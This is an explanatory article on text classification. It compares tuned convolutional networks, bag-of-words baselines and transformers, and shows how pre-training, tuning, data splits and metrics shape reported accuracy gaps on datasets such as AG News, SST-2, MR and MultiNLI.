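# Tuned convolutional networks versus transformers in text classification, and what neglected baselines imply

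## How text classifiers work and how they are scored

Researchers have repeatedly claimed that older, simpler text classification models, if trained carefully, match or beat transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. Whether this is true depends on how much of each reported gap comes from the models' design rather than from unequal tuning, earlier training on other text, coding errors or chance.

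Text classification means assigning predefined categories to a piece of text. It is used to filter spam, sort news and index scholarly articles. In single-label classification, each text belongs to exactly one category, so a report on a football final goes under Sports rather than World, Business or Sci/Tech. In multi-label classification, a text can have several categories, so a European Union regulation on cod quotas might carry the labels "sea fish", "fishing quota" and "North Sea". In both cases, the classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and researchers then test it on texts it was not trained on.

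### Counting words

The simplest classifiers start from a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built a typical version using the 50,000 most frequent words in the training data, so each text became a list of 50,000 numbers, nearly all zero.

Raw counts give heavy weight to words like "the", which carry no information about the topic. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. If a word occurs in every text, its count is multiplied by log 1, which is zero, so the word drops out. In a collection of 120,000 texts, each occurrence of a word found in 1,200 of them is weighted by the natural logarithm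 of 100, or about 4.6.

A linear classifier then holds one weight for each word and class. To score a class, it multiplies each TF-IDF value by the matching weight and adds up the results and a constant. It predicts the class with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class gets the highest total on as many labelled examples as possible. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression, which converts the totals into probabilities. The linear support vector machine (SVM), another common choice, is trained to separate the classes by a wide margin.

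Such a model can recover some of the lost word order by counting short phrases (n-grams) as well as single words. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 500,000 most frequent n-grams of up to five words. On AG News, a collection of short news items, TF-IDF weighting cut the single-word model's error from 11.19% to 10.36%, and adding phrases cut it to 7.64%, the lowest error of any model they tested, including neural networks. On Yelp reviews with one to five stars, adding phrases raised the error from 40.14% to 45.20%. The term "bag of words" therefore covers models that differ considerably in accuracy, and a new method that beats the single-word version may not beat the best word-count model for that dataset.

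### A one-layer convolutional network

Word order matters most when one word can reverse the meaning of its neighbours. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher and colleagues (2013) observed that word-count classifiers can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome". On single sentences, though, accuracy at telling positive from negative had not passed 80% for several years, partly because of hard cases of negation.

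A convolutional network (CNN) captures local order by sliding small learned filters over neighbouring words or characters. The CNN design that later comparisons use most, from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), has only one layer of filters.

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (300 in Kim's experiments) arranged so that words with similar uses have similar lists. A sentence of n words becomes a table with n rows. A filter is a block of weights, w, that covers m consecutive rows. At position i the network multiplies each number in those rows by the corresponding weight, sums the products, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the result through a function f:

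c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+m-1} + b)

Here x_{i:i+m-1} stands for the vectors of words i to i+m−1. Kim's experiments used the rectified linear unit (ReLU) for f, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Moving the filter along the sentence one word at a time yields n − m + 1 values, called the feature map. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest, which measures how strongly the pattern occurred at its best match but not where or how many times it occurred. Pooling also produces one number per filter for sentences of any length.

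In a toy example, each word vector has two numbers: "not" is (1,0), "good" is (0,1) and "film" is (0,0). The filter is two words wide, with weights (1,0) for the first word and (0,1) for the second, a bias of −1 and ReLU.

| Text | First window | Second window | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good film | "not good": 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | "good film": 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0 | 1 |
| good film not | "good film": 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0 | "film not": 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0 | 0 |

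The filter responds only to "not" directly followed by "good" in these two texts. Single-word counts are the same for both texts, since each contains every word once. Counts of two-word phrases differ, because "not good" occurs only in the first. The filter's advantage over phrase counts is that it can generalize to new phrases. If "great" had the vector (0, 0.9), "not great" would score 0.9 even if the phrase never occurred in the training data, whereas a phrase counter treats "not great" and "not good" as unrelated.

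Kim's network has 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), so it reduces every sentence to 300 pooled values. During training, dropout sets a random half of these values to zero at each step, which stops the network from depending on particular combinations of them. The output layer is again a linear classifier, but it uses these 300 learned features instead of the word-count model's tens of thousands of counts.

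For single-label tasks, the output layer converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax fits multi-label tasks badly because the probabilities must add up to one. *Even the Simplest Baseline Needs Careful Re-investigation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual replacement, which applies a separate sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−s), to each label's score s. The same three scores become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and the classifier can assign every label whose value passes a threshold.

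The filter widths, the number of filters and the dropout rate are hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training. Kim chose them by a search on one dataset and used the same values for all seven datasets in the paper. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that even this simple network requires many more such choices than an SVM or logistic regression. How carefully researchers make these choices can change which model scores best in a comparison.

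### Self-attention and pre-training

A filter five words wide cannot connect "not" with an adjective twelve words later. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a machine translation model that removes this limit through self-attention. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. From each vector, the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. The token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. If the scaled products for a three-token text are 2, 0 and 0, the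 weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first token's value contributes most to the average, regardless of its distance from the token being updated. Since this calculation ignores position, the transformer adds a position signal to each token's vector at the start. A full model runs several of these calculations in parallel and stacks many layers. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs.

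Transformers owe much of their standing in text classification to a training procedure that does not depend on self-attention. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer in two stages. In pre-training, they used about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, without any labels for the later task. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. In fine-tuning, they added a new output layer and continued training on labelled examples of one task, adjusting all the weights. The smaller BERT model has 110 million weights, and the new layer for a two-class task adds only 1,536, so nearly all the weights in the final classifier start from their pre-trained values.

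The alternative is training from scratch, in which the weights start at random and the model learns only from the task's labelled data. BERT's pre-training text is about 15,000 times larger than MR, a standard labelled dataset of 10,662 sentences from film reviews, each about 20 words long.

Kim's network falls between the two. Its filters start at random, but its best versions use word vectors that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Kim got 76.1% accuracy on MR with random vectors, 81.0% with pre-trained vectors, and 81.5% when the pre-trained vectors were adjusted during training. The network still gets much less from pre-training than BERT does, because it starts with the same vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. Comparing Kim's network with BERT therefore means comparing different architectures and different amounts of pre-training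 at once. The two can be separated, because convolutional networks can also be pre-trained, as Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) did in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*

### Data splits and scores

Researchers divide labelled data into three parts. They fit the model's weights on the training set, use the validation (or development) set to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, and compute the final score on the test set. They keep the validation and test sets separate because someone who tries twenty settings and reports the best score will partly have picked the setting that happened to suit those particular texts, and the score will tend to fall on new ones.

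Papers differ in how they split the data. Where a dataset had no validation set, Kim set aside a random 10% of the training data, while Chen and colleagues set aside 20%. MR also has no official test set. Kim used ten-fold cross-validation on it, dividing the data into ten parts, testing on each part after training on the other nine, and averaging the ten scores. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a 2022 survey by Scherp, Diera and colleagues that has since been extended to include work from 2026, uses a fixed split with two-thirds of the sentences for training. The MR scores in two papers may therefore come from models trained on noticeably different amounts of data.

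The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is misleading when classes differ greatly in size. If 90 of 100 texts belong to class A and 10 to class B, a classifier that labels every text A is 90% accurate but identifies none of the B texts.

F1 guards against this by combining two quantities. Precision is the share of the classifier's assignments to a class that are right. Recall is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either one is low. Papers average it in three ways:

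- Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class and takes the plain average, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In the example above, class A gets 0.95 and class B gets 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.47.
- Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all classes before computing anything. In single-label tasks it equals accuracy, as Scherp and colleagues note, because each mistake counts once as a false alarm for the chosen class and once as a miss for the true one.
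- Sample-based F1, for multi-label tasks, computes F1 for each document and averages over documents. If the cod regulation has three true labels and the classifier proposes two, one of them correct, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4.

When there are thousands of possible labels, researchers often prefer precision at k (P@k). The classifier ranks all the labels for a document, and P@k is the share of the top k that are correct, averaged over the test documents. The measure needs no threshold, so it suits a system that suggests labels to a human indexer. However, a document with only two true labels cannot score above 0.4 at k = 5, so a P@5 well below P@1 does not necessarily mean that the ranking is poor.

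### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence comes from ten datasets. Six are labeled by topic, three by sentiment, and one, TREC, by the kind of answer a question calls for. Under the TREC scheme in Li and Roth's *Learning Question Classifiers* (2002), "What Canadian city has the largest population?" belongs to the broad class of locations and the narrow class of cities. IMDb is the common name for Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which contains only strongly positive or strongly negative reviews.

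| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test texts | Classes | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic of a news item (title and description) | 120,000 | 7,600 | 4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| IMDb | sentiment of a film review | 25,000 | 25,000 | 2 | Stanford |
| SST-2 | sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 67,000, including phrases | 1,821 | 2 | Tay and colleagues; Kim |
| MR | sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 7,108 | 3,554 | 2 | Scherp and colleagues |
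| TREC | type of answer a question seeks | 5,500 | 500 | 6 broad or 50 narrow | Li and Roth |
| 20 Newsgroups | topic of an online discussion post | 11,314 | 7,532 | 20 | Scherp and colleagues |
| R8 | topic of a Reuters news story | 5,485 | 2,189 | 8 | Scherp and colleagues |
| R52 | topic of a Reuters news story | 6,532 | 2,568 | 52 | Scherp and colleagues |
| ohsumed | disease discussed in a medical abstract | 3,357 | 4,043 | 23 | Scherp and colleagues |
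| EUR-Lex | subjects of a European Union legal document (multi-label) | 15,449 | 3,865 | 3,956 | Chen and colleagues |

These datasets amount to fewer than ten independent tests because some share source text. Socher and colleagues built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, from the MR sentences, and R8 and R52 are both subsets of one collection of Reuters stories from 1987. Winning on both datasets in such a pair is weaker evidence than winning on two unrelated datasets.

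The same dataset name can also refer to different data. SST-2 has 9,613 whole sentences, including the test set. The figure of 67,000 includes phrases from within those sentences, which Socher and colleagues also had people label and many researchers use for training. Zhang and Wallace trained only on whole sentences, so their models had far fewer examples. For 20 Newsgroups, *Attention-Guided Feature Fusion (AGFF) Model for Integrating Statistical and Semantic Features* (2025) describes removing message headers and quoted text before training. Headers can reveal the topic, so scores on stripped posts and full posts are not comparable.

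Some labels are open to dispute. Li and Roth give the example "What do bats eat?", which could fall under food, plant or animal, yet their annotators had to choose one class for every question. A classifier that picks a different but defensible class is marked wrong.

Text length also varies widely, and it affects what each architecture can do. A TREC question averages 10 words, so a five-word filter spans half of it. A 20 Newsgroups post averages 551 words, so the same filter spans less than a hundredth of it. Covering so little text at a time need not hurt a convolutional network or a word-count model if a few words anywhere in the post reveal its topic, but it does hurt when the right label depends on how distant parts of the text relate to each other.

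## Separating architecture from pre-training

BERT and Kim's network differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the gap between their scores cannot show how much each difference contributes. Measuring the two effects separately requires four models: a transformer and a convolutional network, each trained once from scratch and once after pre-training on the same text.

In 2021, Tay and colleagues at Google trained convolutional networks and transformers, each with and without pre-training. Their accuracy scores on AG News, for one of the three kinds of convolution they tried, show how much the apparent effect of architecture depends on which models are compared.

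| | From scratch | Pre-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.25 | 93.54 | 9.29 |
| Lightweight convolution | 87.22 | 93.63 | 6.41 |

Comparing a pre-trained model with one trained from scratch can make either architecture look better. The pre-trained transformer beats the from-scratch convolutional network by 6.32 points, but the pre-trained convolutional network beats the from-scratch transformer by 9.38 points.

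The 6.32-point gap breaks down in two ways. Swapping the convolution for a transformer first lowers the score by 2.97 points, and pre-training then adds 9.29. Pre-training the convolution first adds 6.41 points, and swapping in the transformer then lowers the score by 0.09. The amounts depend on the order because pre-training helps the transformer more than the convolution. In either order, though, pre-training accounts for all of the transformer's lead.

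### Three convolutions in place of self-attention

The transformer in this experiment follows T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. An encoder processes the input, and a decoder produces the output, which in classification is the label. Each has 12 layers. Tay and colleagues kept this layout for the convolutional models but replaced self-attention with a convolution in every layer. All the models have about 230 million parameters.

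Each filter in Kim's network covers every number in a word's vector. A depthwise convolution instead handles each entry of the vector, called a channel, separately. For channel c at position i, a filter k tokens wide gives

O_{i,c} = Σ_{j=1}^{k} W_{c,j} · X_{i+j−⌈(k+1)/2⌉, c}

where X holds the token vectors and W the learned weights. With k = 7, the window runs from three tokens before position i to three tokens after it. A layer with 768 channels then needs 7 × 768 = 5,376 filter weights, whereas an ordinary convolution that mixes every channel with every other would need about 4.1 million.

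The lightweight convolution reduces this further. It divides the d channels into H groups that share a filter, and it applies softmax to each filter so that its weights are positive and sum to one:

O_{i,c} = Σ_{j=1}^{k} softmax(W_ĉ)_j · X_{i+j−⌈(k+1)/2⌉, c}, with ĉ = ⌈cH/d⌉

Tay and colleagues used H = 2, which leaves 14 filter weights per layer. A lightweight convolution outputs a weighted average of seven neighbouring tokens, using weights that depend only on distance and are fixed after training. Self-attention also produces a weighted average, but its weights depend on what the tokens are.

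The dynamic convolution replaces the fixed filter W_ĉ with f(X_i)_ĉ, where f is a learned linear function of the token at position i. The filter at "not" can therefore give most of its weight to the next token, while the filter at "the" weights the whole window evenly. Unlike self-attention weights, these filter weights do not depend on the other tokens in the window.

A dilated convolution covers a wider window by skipping tokens. In its standard form, with spacing r, the jth weight of a filter of width k multiplies the token at position i + r(j − ⌈(k+1)/2⌉) to produce the output at position i, so a filter of width 7 with r = 2 spans 13 tokens. In the dilated models, the filter width grows from 4 in the first layers to 31 in the last.

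In every variant, a gate before the convolution computes W^I X ⊙ sigmoid(W^S X), which scales each entry of W^I X by a learned factor between zero and one. The variants keep the attention between decoder and encoder, so the decoder can still use any part of the input when it produces the label. The experiment therefore tests whether a classifier needs self-attention, but not whether it needs any attention at all.

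Tay and colleagues pre-trained every model on C4, a large collection of web text, for 524,000 steps of 65,536 tokens, or about 34 billion tokens. They removed 15% of each text in spans of three tokens and trained the model to generate the missing spans. They then fine-tuned each model on each task for up to 100,000 steps, choosing among learning rates of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001.

### Accuracy with and without pre-training

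The comparison covers seven classification datasets. Civil Comments and Wiki Toxic contain online comments labeled as toxic or not, and S140 contains tweets labeled as positive or negative. The scores below are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Transformer, from scratch | Best convolution, from scratch | Transformer, pre-trained | Lightweight, pre-trained | Dilated, pre-trained | Dynamic, pre-trained |
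|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 77.22 | 79.94 | 81.16 | 81.47 | 81.67 | 81.83 |
| Wiki Toxic | 91.93 | 92.29 | 91.46 | 93.61 | 93.84 | 93.76 |
| IMDb | 84.81 | 85.88 | 94.16 | 93.60 | 93.92 | 93.35 |
| SST-2 | 78.44 | 82.80 | 92.09 | 92.20 | 92.09 | 91.59 |
| S140 | 58.84 | 60.84 | 61.65 | 61.65 | 62.85 | 62.45 |
| TREC | 78.00 | 82.20 | 93.60 | 93.60 | 94.20 | 92.40 |
| AG News | 84.25 | 87.22 | 93.54 | 93.63 | 93.26 | 93.93 |

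On most of these datasets, pre-training matters far more than architecture. It raises the transformer's score from 84.25 to 93.54 on AG News and from 78.44 to 92.09 on SST-2. When both architectures are pre-trained, the best convolutional model leads by only 0.39 points on AG News and 0.11 on SST-2, which may be due to chance. Without pre-training, the best convolutional model leads on all seven datasets, by up to 4.36 points, but the transformer trained from scratch is a weak baseline, scoring about eight points below the best word-count model on AG News.

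Convolutional models also benefit from pre-training. The dilated model gains 12.02 points on AG News, more than the transformer does. On S140, it has the lowest score of the four models when trained from scratch (55.62) and the highest after pre-training (62.85). The ranking of architectures trained from scratch is therefore a poor guide to their ranking after pre-training.

### How many tasks the convolutions won

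Tay and colleagues state that pre-trained convolutions outperform the transformer on seven of eight tasks, but in their reported scores they do so on only six. The transformer wins on IMDb and, narrowly, on COGS, where the model must produce a logical representation of a sentence. On COGS sentences that combine words in ways absent from the training data, the transformer scores 77.5% and the convolution 76.9%. On sentences like those in training, both score 95%.

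The paper also says that all the convolutional models beat the transformer on both toxicity datasets, which is true only after pre-training. When trained from scratch on Wiki Toxic, the lightweight (91.05) and dynamic (90.06) models score below the transformer (91.93).

The six wins also come from comparing one transformer with the best of three convolutions, and the best variant changes from dataset to dataset. Each variant alone beats the pre-trained transformer on four of the seven classification datasets. The lightweight model ties on two and loses on one, the dilated model ties on one and loses on two, and the dynamic model loses on three. Someone who had to choose one convolution in advance could expect at most a small advantage.

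The convolutions have their largest lead on Wiki Toxic, where every variant beats the transformer by more than two points. This is also the only dataset on which pre-training lowered the transformer's accuracy, while all three convolutions improved. A poor fine-tuning run could explain this pattern just as well as a real weakness of self-attention on toxic comments.

Tay and colleagues report the peak score on validation data, with no separate test. This favours the convolutions, which get nine chances at a high peak (three variants at three learning rates), while the transformer gets three. The transformer, however, used a design that the developers of T5 had already refined, whereas Tay and colleagues did not tune convolutional settings such as filter width and expected that doing so would improve the results. Because these biases work in opposite directions and most margins are below one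 point, the fairest reading is that the two architectures are about equal at classifying single texts.

### Why sentence pairs are harder for convolutions

The near-tie disappears when a task involves comparing two texts. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The pre-trained convolutions reached about 75% accuracy and the transformer about 84%. In SQuAD, the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. The convolutions scored about 70 on F1 and the transformer about 90.

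The usual approach is to join the two texts and give them to the encoder as one input. If the premise is "The committee rejected the plan" and the hypothesis is "The plan passed", self-attention can link "passed" directly to "rejected", wherever the two words are. A transformer encoder provides these links between texts, called cross-attention, without extra parts. Tay and colleagues attribute the convolutions' failure to the lack of cross-attention, which they say leaves the premise no way to interact with the hypothesis.

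A convolutional network can connect the premise and hypothesis in many short pairs. A filter of width seven carries information three tokens in each direction per layer, so twelve layers carry it up to 36 tokens. But a convolution cannot select a distant word because of its meaning. Information about "rejected" in one sentence can reach "passed" in the other only through the windows in between, where it mixes with information about the other words.

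Tay and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a single layer of cross-attention to the convolutional encoder. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose to about 83%, within about one point of the transformer. This is good evidence that the missing links caused most of the deficit, although the figures are approximate and the paper gives no such result for SQuAD. With the added layer, the encoder is also no longer purely convolutional.

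Two studies with similar set-ups confirm the weakness. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) also pre-trained 12-layer encoder-decoder models on C4, for 524,288 steps. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that mostly require relating two pieces of text, the transformer averaged 71.66, the lightweight convolution 63.07 and the dynamic convolution 58.30. They used the same hyperparameters for every architecture, so these convolutions were untuned too.

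*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) then varied model size. At about 220 million parameters, the lightweight convolution scored 73.8 on GLUE, an older set of tasks also made up mostly of sentence pairs, and the transformer scored 83.8. Enlarging the convolution did not close the gap. At 2.3 billion parameters it scored 73.3, below its score at a third of that size, while a transformer with 2.9 billion scored 87.8.

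Worse pre-training does not fully explain the convolution's deficit in that study. A lightweight convolution with 741 million parameters predicted held-out text almost exactly as well as a transformer with 223 million (log-perplexity of 1.76 against 1.75, where lower is better). After fine-tuning, it trailed the transformer by 7.0 points on GLUE and 10.0 on SQuAD. GLUE and SuperGLUE scores are averages over mostly sentence-pair tasks, so these results do not show whether convolutions still match transformers on single texts at larger sizes.

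Some practical systems encode the two texts separately. A search engine, for example, can encode every document in advance and compare each one with the query afterwards, because running the full model on every pair would be too slow. Tay and colleagues expected pre-trained convolutions to do well in this setup but did not test it.

### Encoders trained on the same text

The same confound affects comparisons between transformers. ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT from 2024, outscored the earlier DeBERTaV3 on several benchmarks, but ModernBERT's developers did not release its training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, 2025) therefore trained a French ModernBERT on the same 275-billion-token collection used to train French models with the DeBERTaV3 and older RoBERTa designs. They tuned the fine-tuning settings for each model and averaged the results over five seeds.

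When the models were pre-trained on the same text, the order reversed and DeBERTaV3 scored highest on every task. Its margin depended on the kind of task, much as in the comparison of convolutions and transformers. On single Amazon reviews, the three models scored between 95.07% and 95.63%. On XNLI, a multilingual version of MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 81.75%, ModernBERT 83.28% and DeBERTaV3 84.82%.

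Even so, the experiment does not isolate architecture, because the models shared training text but differed in training objective, number of passes and computing time. ModernBERT learned by filling in hidden words, while DeBERTaV3 learned by judging whether a smaller network had replaced each token, which gave it something to learn from at every position. DeBERTaV3 went through the text once and ModernBERT about three times, yet DeBERTaV3 took roughly twice as much computing time (2,700 GPU-hours against 1,300). Antoun and colleagues attribute much of that difference to software optimisations that DeBERTaV3 lacks.

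The training objective can have a large effect. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of transformers trained with identical data, layer sizes and recipes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair had an encoder trained like BERT to predict hidden words and a decoder trained like GPT to predict the next word. The encoders were better at classification. On MultiNLI, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion, even after the decoder had a further 50 billion tokens of training in hidden-word prediction. A comparison between a convolutional network and a large chat model, which is usually a decoder, therefore mixes at least three differences: architecture, amount of pre-training and training objective.

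These two experiments involved only transformers. *Avey-B* (Acharya and Hammoud, 2026) describes a newer alternative, an encoder without self-attention. The encoder splits a text into blocks and retrieves the blocks most relevant to each one. Its layers alternate between mixing tokens with fixed learned weights and mixing them according to their similarity. The base version of Avey-B scored 92.94% on SST-2, compared with 92.32% for ModernBERT. ModernBERT scored higher on MultiNLI, with 86.72% compared with 83.58% for Avey-B.

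This looks like the earlier split between single texts and pairs, but it is weaker evidence. Avey-B was pre-trained on about one-eleventh as much text as ModernBERT, which could by itself explain the MultiNLI deficit. Avey-B also tied with ModernBERT on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. However, Avey-B's similarity layers can match words across two texts, so a pure convolution might not have done as well.

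### Mixing convolution and attention

The success of one added cross-attention layer raises the question of how many attention layers a model needs. The number affects how much computation longer texts require, because doubling the length of a text only doubles the computation in a convolution.

Kim and Park (2026) tested this in *MaBERT* with 12-layer encoders built from self-attention layers and Mamba layers in different proportions. A Mamba layer applies a short depthwise convolution, then processes the text in order, updating a fixed-size summary. All the encoders were pre-trained on the same text for the same number of steps. The accuracies below are averages over five seeds. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

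| Layers | SST-2 | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mamba | 87.8 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| 12 self-attention | 89.1 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| 8 Mamba, 4 self-attention | 90.4 | 80.9 | 86.7 |

Without self-attention, the encoder loses 1.3 points on single sentences but 5.1 and 6.8 points on the two pair tasks. Four attention layers are enough to remove the deficit. The Mamba summary can carry information across the whole input, so the result suggests that the difficulty with pairs comes more from selecting the right distant word than from reaching it.

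Kim and Park ran this comparison with only a tenth of their full pre-training, and encoders with Mamba layers have more parameters at the same depth. A later comparison in the same paper changed more than the architecture. After full pre-training, their mixed encoder scored 83.5% on MultiNLI and BERT scored 82.6%, but the mixed encoder also used a new method of combining token vectors into a single vector for the classifier. With the conventional method, it scored 81.6%, below BERT.

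Convolutions are prominent in LFM2, a family of language models for phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025) describes an automated search over layer types, including attention, Mamba and short convolutions, under limits on speed and memory. The search repeatedly produced designs with convolutions in most layers and attention in a few. The versions with 350 million to 1.2 billion parameters have 16 layers, ten with convolutions and six with attention.

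Each convolutional layer computes three vectors, B, C and h̃, from every token. It multiplies B by h̃ entry by entry, runs a depthwise convolution three tokens wide over the result, and multiplies the output by C before a final linear step. This closely resembles the gated block that Tay and colleagues pre-trained four years earlier, but adds a second gate after the convolution. According to Liquid AI, adding Mamba or similar layers under the same limits did not improve quality. The company's search favored speed on phone processors and measured quality on internal tests, so it shows that convolutions offer good quality for their speed, but not that they would be the best choice if speed didn't matter.

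Work on larger text-generating models supports the same conclusion, though the tests were of prediction and generation, not fine-tuned classification. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters and attention in a quarter of its layers scored 0.914 on question-answering text, where lower is better. A purely recurrent model, which like Mamba carries a running summary, scored 0.921, and a pure transformer scored 0.933. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a model with a small share of attention layers also beat both pure forms. In *Deconstructing Attention* (2025), a 24-layer model performed about as well as a standard transformer when only its last layer kept standard attention and the others used a simplified form.

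Adding convolutions to a pre-trained transformer does not necessarily help. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports inserting short convolutions, which are common in recent recurrent models, after pre-training. They brought no gain in a model with 8 billion parameters, and training failed to converge in one with 1.7 billion. The value of a convolutional layer can therefore depend on whether it was present during pre-training, which a comparison of finished models would miss.

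## Where convolutional and word-count models stand against transformers

Convolutional networks and transformers classify single texts about equally well after the same pre-training. Most downloadable pre-trained models are transformers, however, so people usually choose between training a small model on their own labelled texts, fine-tuning a pre-trained transformer on them, and prompting a large language model. Small models come within a few points of fine-tuned transformers at classifying texts by topic, and sometimes beat them, but trail by about ten points at classifying the sentiment of single sentences.

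### Simple models before BERT

Simple classifiers already rivalled much deeper networks in the years before BERT. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, introduced fastText, which learns a short vector for every word and two-word phrase, averages the vectors in a text and passes the average to a linear classifier. The class probabilities are

softmax(BAx)

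where x is the normalized count of each word and phrase, A holds their vectors and B holds the classifier's weights. Since nothing nonlinear happens between A and B, fastText is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier with the single weight table BA. The difference is that all the information about a word has to fit into a vector of ten numbers. This forces words and classes to share what the model learns, which can help with classes that have few examples.

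Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, built a model called SWEM on pre-trained word vectors. One version takes the average and the maximum of each vector entry across all the words in a text and passes both to a small classifier. The pooling step has no weights to train and ignores word order.

Le, Cerisara and Denis (2017), in *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?*, tested Kim's one-layer design on datasets much larger than MR. The table compares the one-layer models with a 29-layer convolutional network that reads individual characters. Yahoo Answers has ten topics, and DBpedia sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 kinds. Scores are accuracies in percent.

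| Model | AG News | Yahoo Answers | DBpedia | Yelp, 2 classes | Yelp, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with phrases | 92.4 | 68.5 | 98.7 | 95.4 | 54.8 |
| fastText with two-word phrases | 92.5 | 72.3 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 63.9 |
| SWEM, average and maximum | 92.7 | 73.5 | 98.6 | 93.8 | 61.1 |
| One-layer CNN on words | 92.2 | 73.0 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 64.9 |
| 29-layer CNN on characters | 91.3 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 64.7 |

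The one-layer network beat the 29-layer network on three datasets and tied on a fourth. The difference could come from pre-training rather than depth, because only the one-layer network started from pre-trained word vectors. Le and colleagues therefore also built deep networks that used the same word vectors, and none of them beat the one-layer network on any dataset. Depth did help when the input was characters, raising accuracy on five-class Yelp from 60.3% to 64.1%, probably because a network given characters must first learn to recognize words.

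The simple models were also much faster. One pass through the AG News training data took one second for fastText on a CPU and 51 minutes for the 29-layer network on a GPU.

### Accuracy on five standard datasets

BERT and its successors raised the best scores, but the gains varied widely across datasets. Scherp and colleagues combined published scores on five datasets with results from their own runs. Below, the unigram SVM uses single words and the trigram SVM uses phrases of up to three words, both with TF-IDF weighting. DeBERTa is a later model in the BERT family.

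| Model | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram SVM | 83.44 | 97.49 | 94.70 | 67.40 | 76.36 |
| Trigram SVM | 83.39 | 97.21 | 93.85 | 69.30 | 77.35 |
| CNN with pre-trained word vectors | 82.15 | 95.71 | 87.59 | 58.44 | 77.75 |
| BERT-base | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| DeBERTa-base | 87.60 | 98.30 | 97.10 | 75.94 | 89.98 |

On R8, BERT-base leads the unigram SVM by only 0.54 points, or 12 of the 2,189 test stories, but because both models score close to 100%, it makes about a fifth fewer mistakes. On ohsumed, BERT leads the trigram SVM by 2.16 points but makes only 7% fewer mistakes. On MR, the one sentiment dataset in the table, BERT leads by 9.26 points and makes 41% fewer mistakes.

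The SVMs might do better with tuning. Scherp and colleagues ran them with default settings but searched over learning rates and batch sizes for the transformers. They also list a published SVM that uses class names to adjust its word weights. It scored 97.94% on R8, 95.13% on R52 and 85.51% on 20 Newsgroups, within two points of BERT-base on all three.

The convolutional network scores below both SVMs on all four topic datasets, and on R52 it trails the unigram SVM by 7.11 points. These lower scores may reflect poor training more than a limit of the design. They come from a paper that proposed a graph-based method and used the convolutional network only for comparison.

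Scherp and colleagues also list three higher scores for convolutional networks on MR, from 81.03% to 81.5%. The highest matches Kim's published result, which is not comparable with the others because Kim used cross-validation, which left about 8,600 sentences for training instead of 7,108. Scherp and colleagues meant to exclude results from other splits, so they probably included this one by mistake. Even at 81.5%, the network would trail BERT-base by about five points. Pre-training probably explains most of that gap, since pre-trained convolutions matched a transformer on the closely related SST-2.

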